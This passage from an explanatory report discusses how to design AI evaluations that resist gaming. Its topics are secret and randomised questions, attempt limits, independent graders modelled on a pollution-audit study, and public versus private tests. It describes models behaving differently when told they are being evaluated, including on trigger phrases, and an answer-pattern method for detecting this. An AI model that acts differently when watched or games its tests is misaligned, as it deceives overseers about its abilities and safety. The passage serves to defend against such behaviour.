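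New questions don't help enough if they always test the same areas. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of the textbook, distinguishes hiding the current questions from hiding the pattern testers follow in choosing them. A developer that has seen several past tests can learn the pattern and train for it, as teachers can with exams. To prevent this, testers have to choose at random from a wide range of tasks and keep adding areas they have neglected, guided by incident reports from real use.

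Keeping test questions secret also makes it harder to measure models accurately. Testers need about 400 questions to distinguish a model that gets 50% right from one that gets 55%, according to a rule in the same chapter. A larger test gives a more accurate score, but a developer who sees the questions afterwards also learns more about the next test. Testers can use fewer questions if they choose them to suit each model, but their choices reveal what they consider informative.

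Developers who never see the questions can still learn about them by submitting many models and comparing scores. One remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a clear margin. Singh and colleagues recommend simpler rules for Chatbot Arena, under which nobody may withdraw a score and each developer may test only a few versions at once, perhaps three.

A strict limit on attempts at release tests could do harm, because developers should test often while they are still fixing a model. It would be better to let them practise freely on their own tests, limit attempts only on the official one, and publish every official result. However, a developer that fails because of a faulty question would have to wait for another attempt, which could be expensive.

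### Independent graders

The Gujarat study is the best trial of independent grading, although it concerned pollution audits rather than AI. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other experts recheck a random 20% of their visits. In the second year, they added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The changes were tested together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

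In another part of the experiment, the researchers increased government inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors reported more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because there were still several steps between a reported violation and punishment. More testing of AI models could have as little effect if nobody has to act on the results.

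An AI version of the audit system might charge every large developer a fee, use the fees to pay testers and assign a tester to each developer at random. That would be difficult while only a few organisations have the skills to test the most advanced models. Testers also need access to unreleased systems and confidential information, and a leak could help competitors or attackers.

Existing outside reviews depend on the developer's cooperation. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR thought its own methods at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review. Later, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public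 version. A review can therefore improve a report even if the reviewer has no power over the release.

### Audit tests before and after release

A regulator could combine a public practice test with a private test of the same ability. Suppose models that score 90% on the public test usually score 82% on the private one. If a new model scores 90% on the public test but 70% on the private one, its developer has probably trained for the public test. This method resembles the self-monitoring exams that Koretz and Béguin proposed, which mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the AI version as an aspiration, because testers still have to show that both tests measure the same thing.

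Answer patterns can reveal some models that change their behaviour during a test. A student who misses easy questions but gets hard ones right may have cheated, and a model with an equally odd pattern is worth investigating. To test this method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. In some runs, the instruction covered only one category of harmful request or applied only when a trigger phrase appeared. The method caught at least 80% of these selective cases and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

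This method is useful for choosing which models to examine further, but not for failing them. If five of 100 models were faking in this way, it would catch about four and also flag nine or ten honest ones. It can miss a model that is equally cautious on every question, because the pattern still looks normal. Testers would then need earlier results from the same model for comparison. A model that hid its behaviour without being told to might also do so more subtly.

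Real use provides another check on release tests. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give the example of medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report side effects after a drug is on sale. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and officials then changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI companies could compare reported failures with what they had predicted from their tests. But people may be harmed before a failure is reported, so monitoring can't replace a test for dangers on the scale of a biological weapon. It also raises privacy concerns if companies have to read users' conversations.

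Running several tests costs money too. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of a broad evaluation on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the others. Shorter tests would require much less of both, but only for questions with quick, clear answers. Experts may still need days to judge whether a model could help carry out a long research project.

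### Graded results and process evidence

A single cut score gives a developer no reason to improve a model that already passes. If a system must block 99% of attacks, one that blocks 99.1% and one that blocks 99.99% get the same result, although the first lets through 90 times as many. Publishing the actual rate would show the difference. A regulator could also base access on the rate, so that a system with weaker safeguards could be released only to approved customers. OpenAI planned something similar for Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

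Separate scores would also stop a strong result in one area from hiding a weak one in another. Issues in Science and Technology recommends several measures for this reason. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate their three safety measures with 25 questions each, so this need not take many questions. But somebody still has to decide what combination of scores is good enough, and a long list makes it easier to excuse a bad one. A regulator could limit this by setting a minimum for each important score and using the grades only for systems that meet every minimum.

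Process evidence can help show whether a score is believable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, recommends that developers report the number of questions, who designed the test and how the answer key was created. Reporting these details takes little work compared with running the test, though some may be too sensitive to publish. Such reports have the same weakness as course credits, because a developer can complete every form and still do poor work. An outsider therefore needs to check a sample of the records, much as the Gujarat experts rechecked a fifth of the audits.

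This evidence is most valuable when a model passes by scoring low. It would help a regulator tell a weak model from a weak test to have records of how many attempts the testers made, what tools they gave the model and whether they removed its training to refuse. A release rule could require a minimum level of testing effort before any low score counts, and new tests after a major update. These requirements would make testing slower and more expensive, so a developer in a close race would have a strong reason to resist them.
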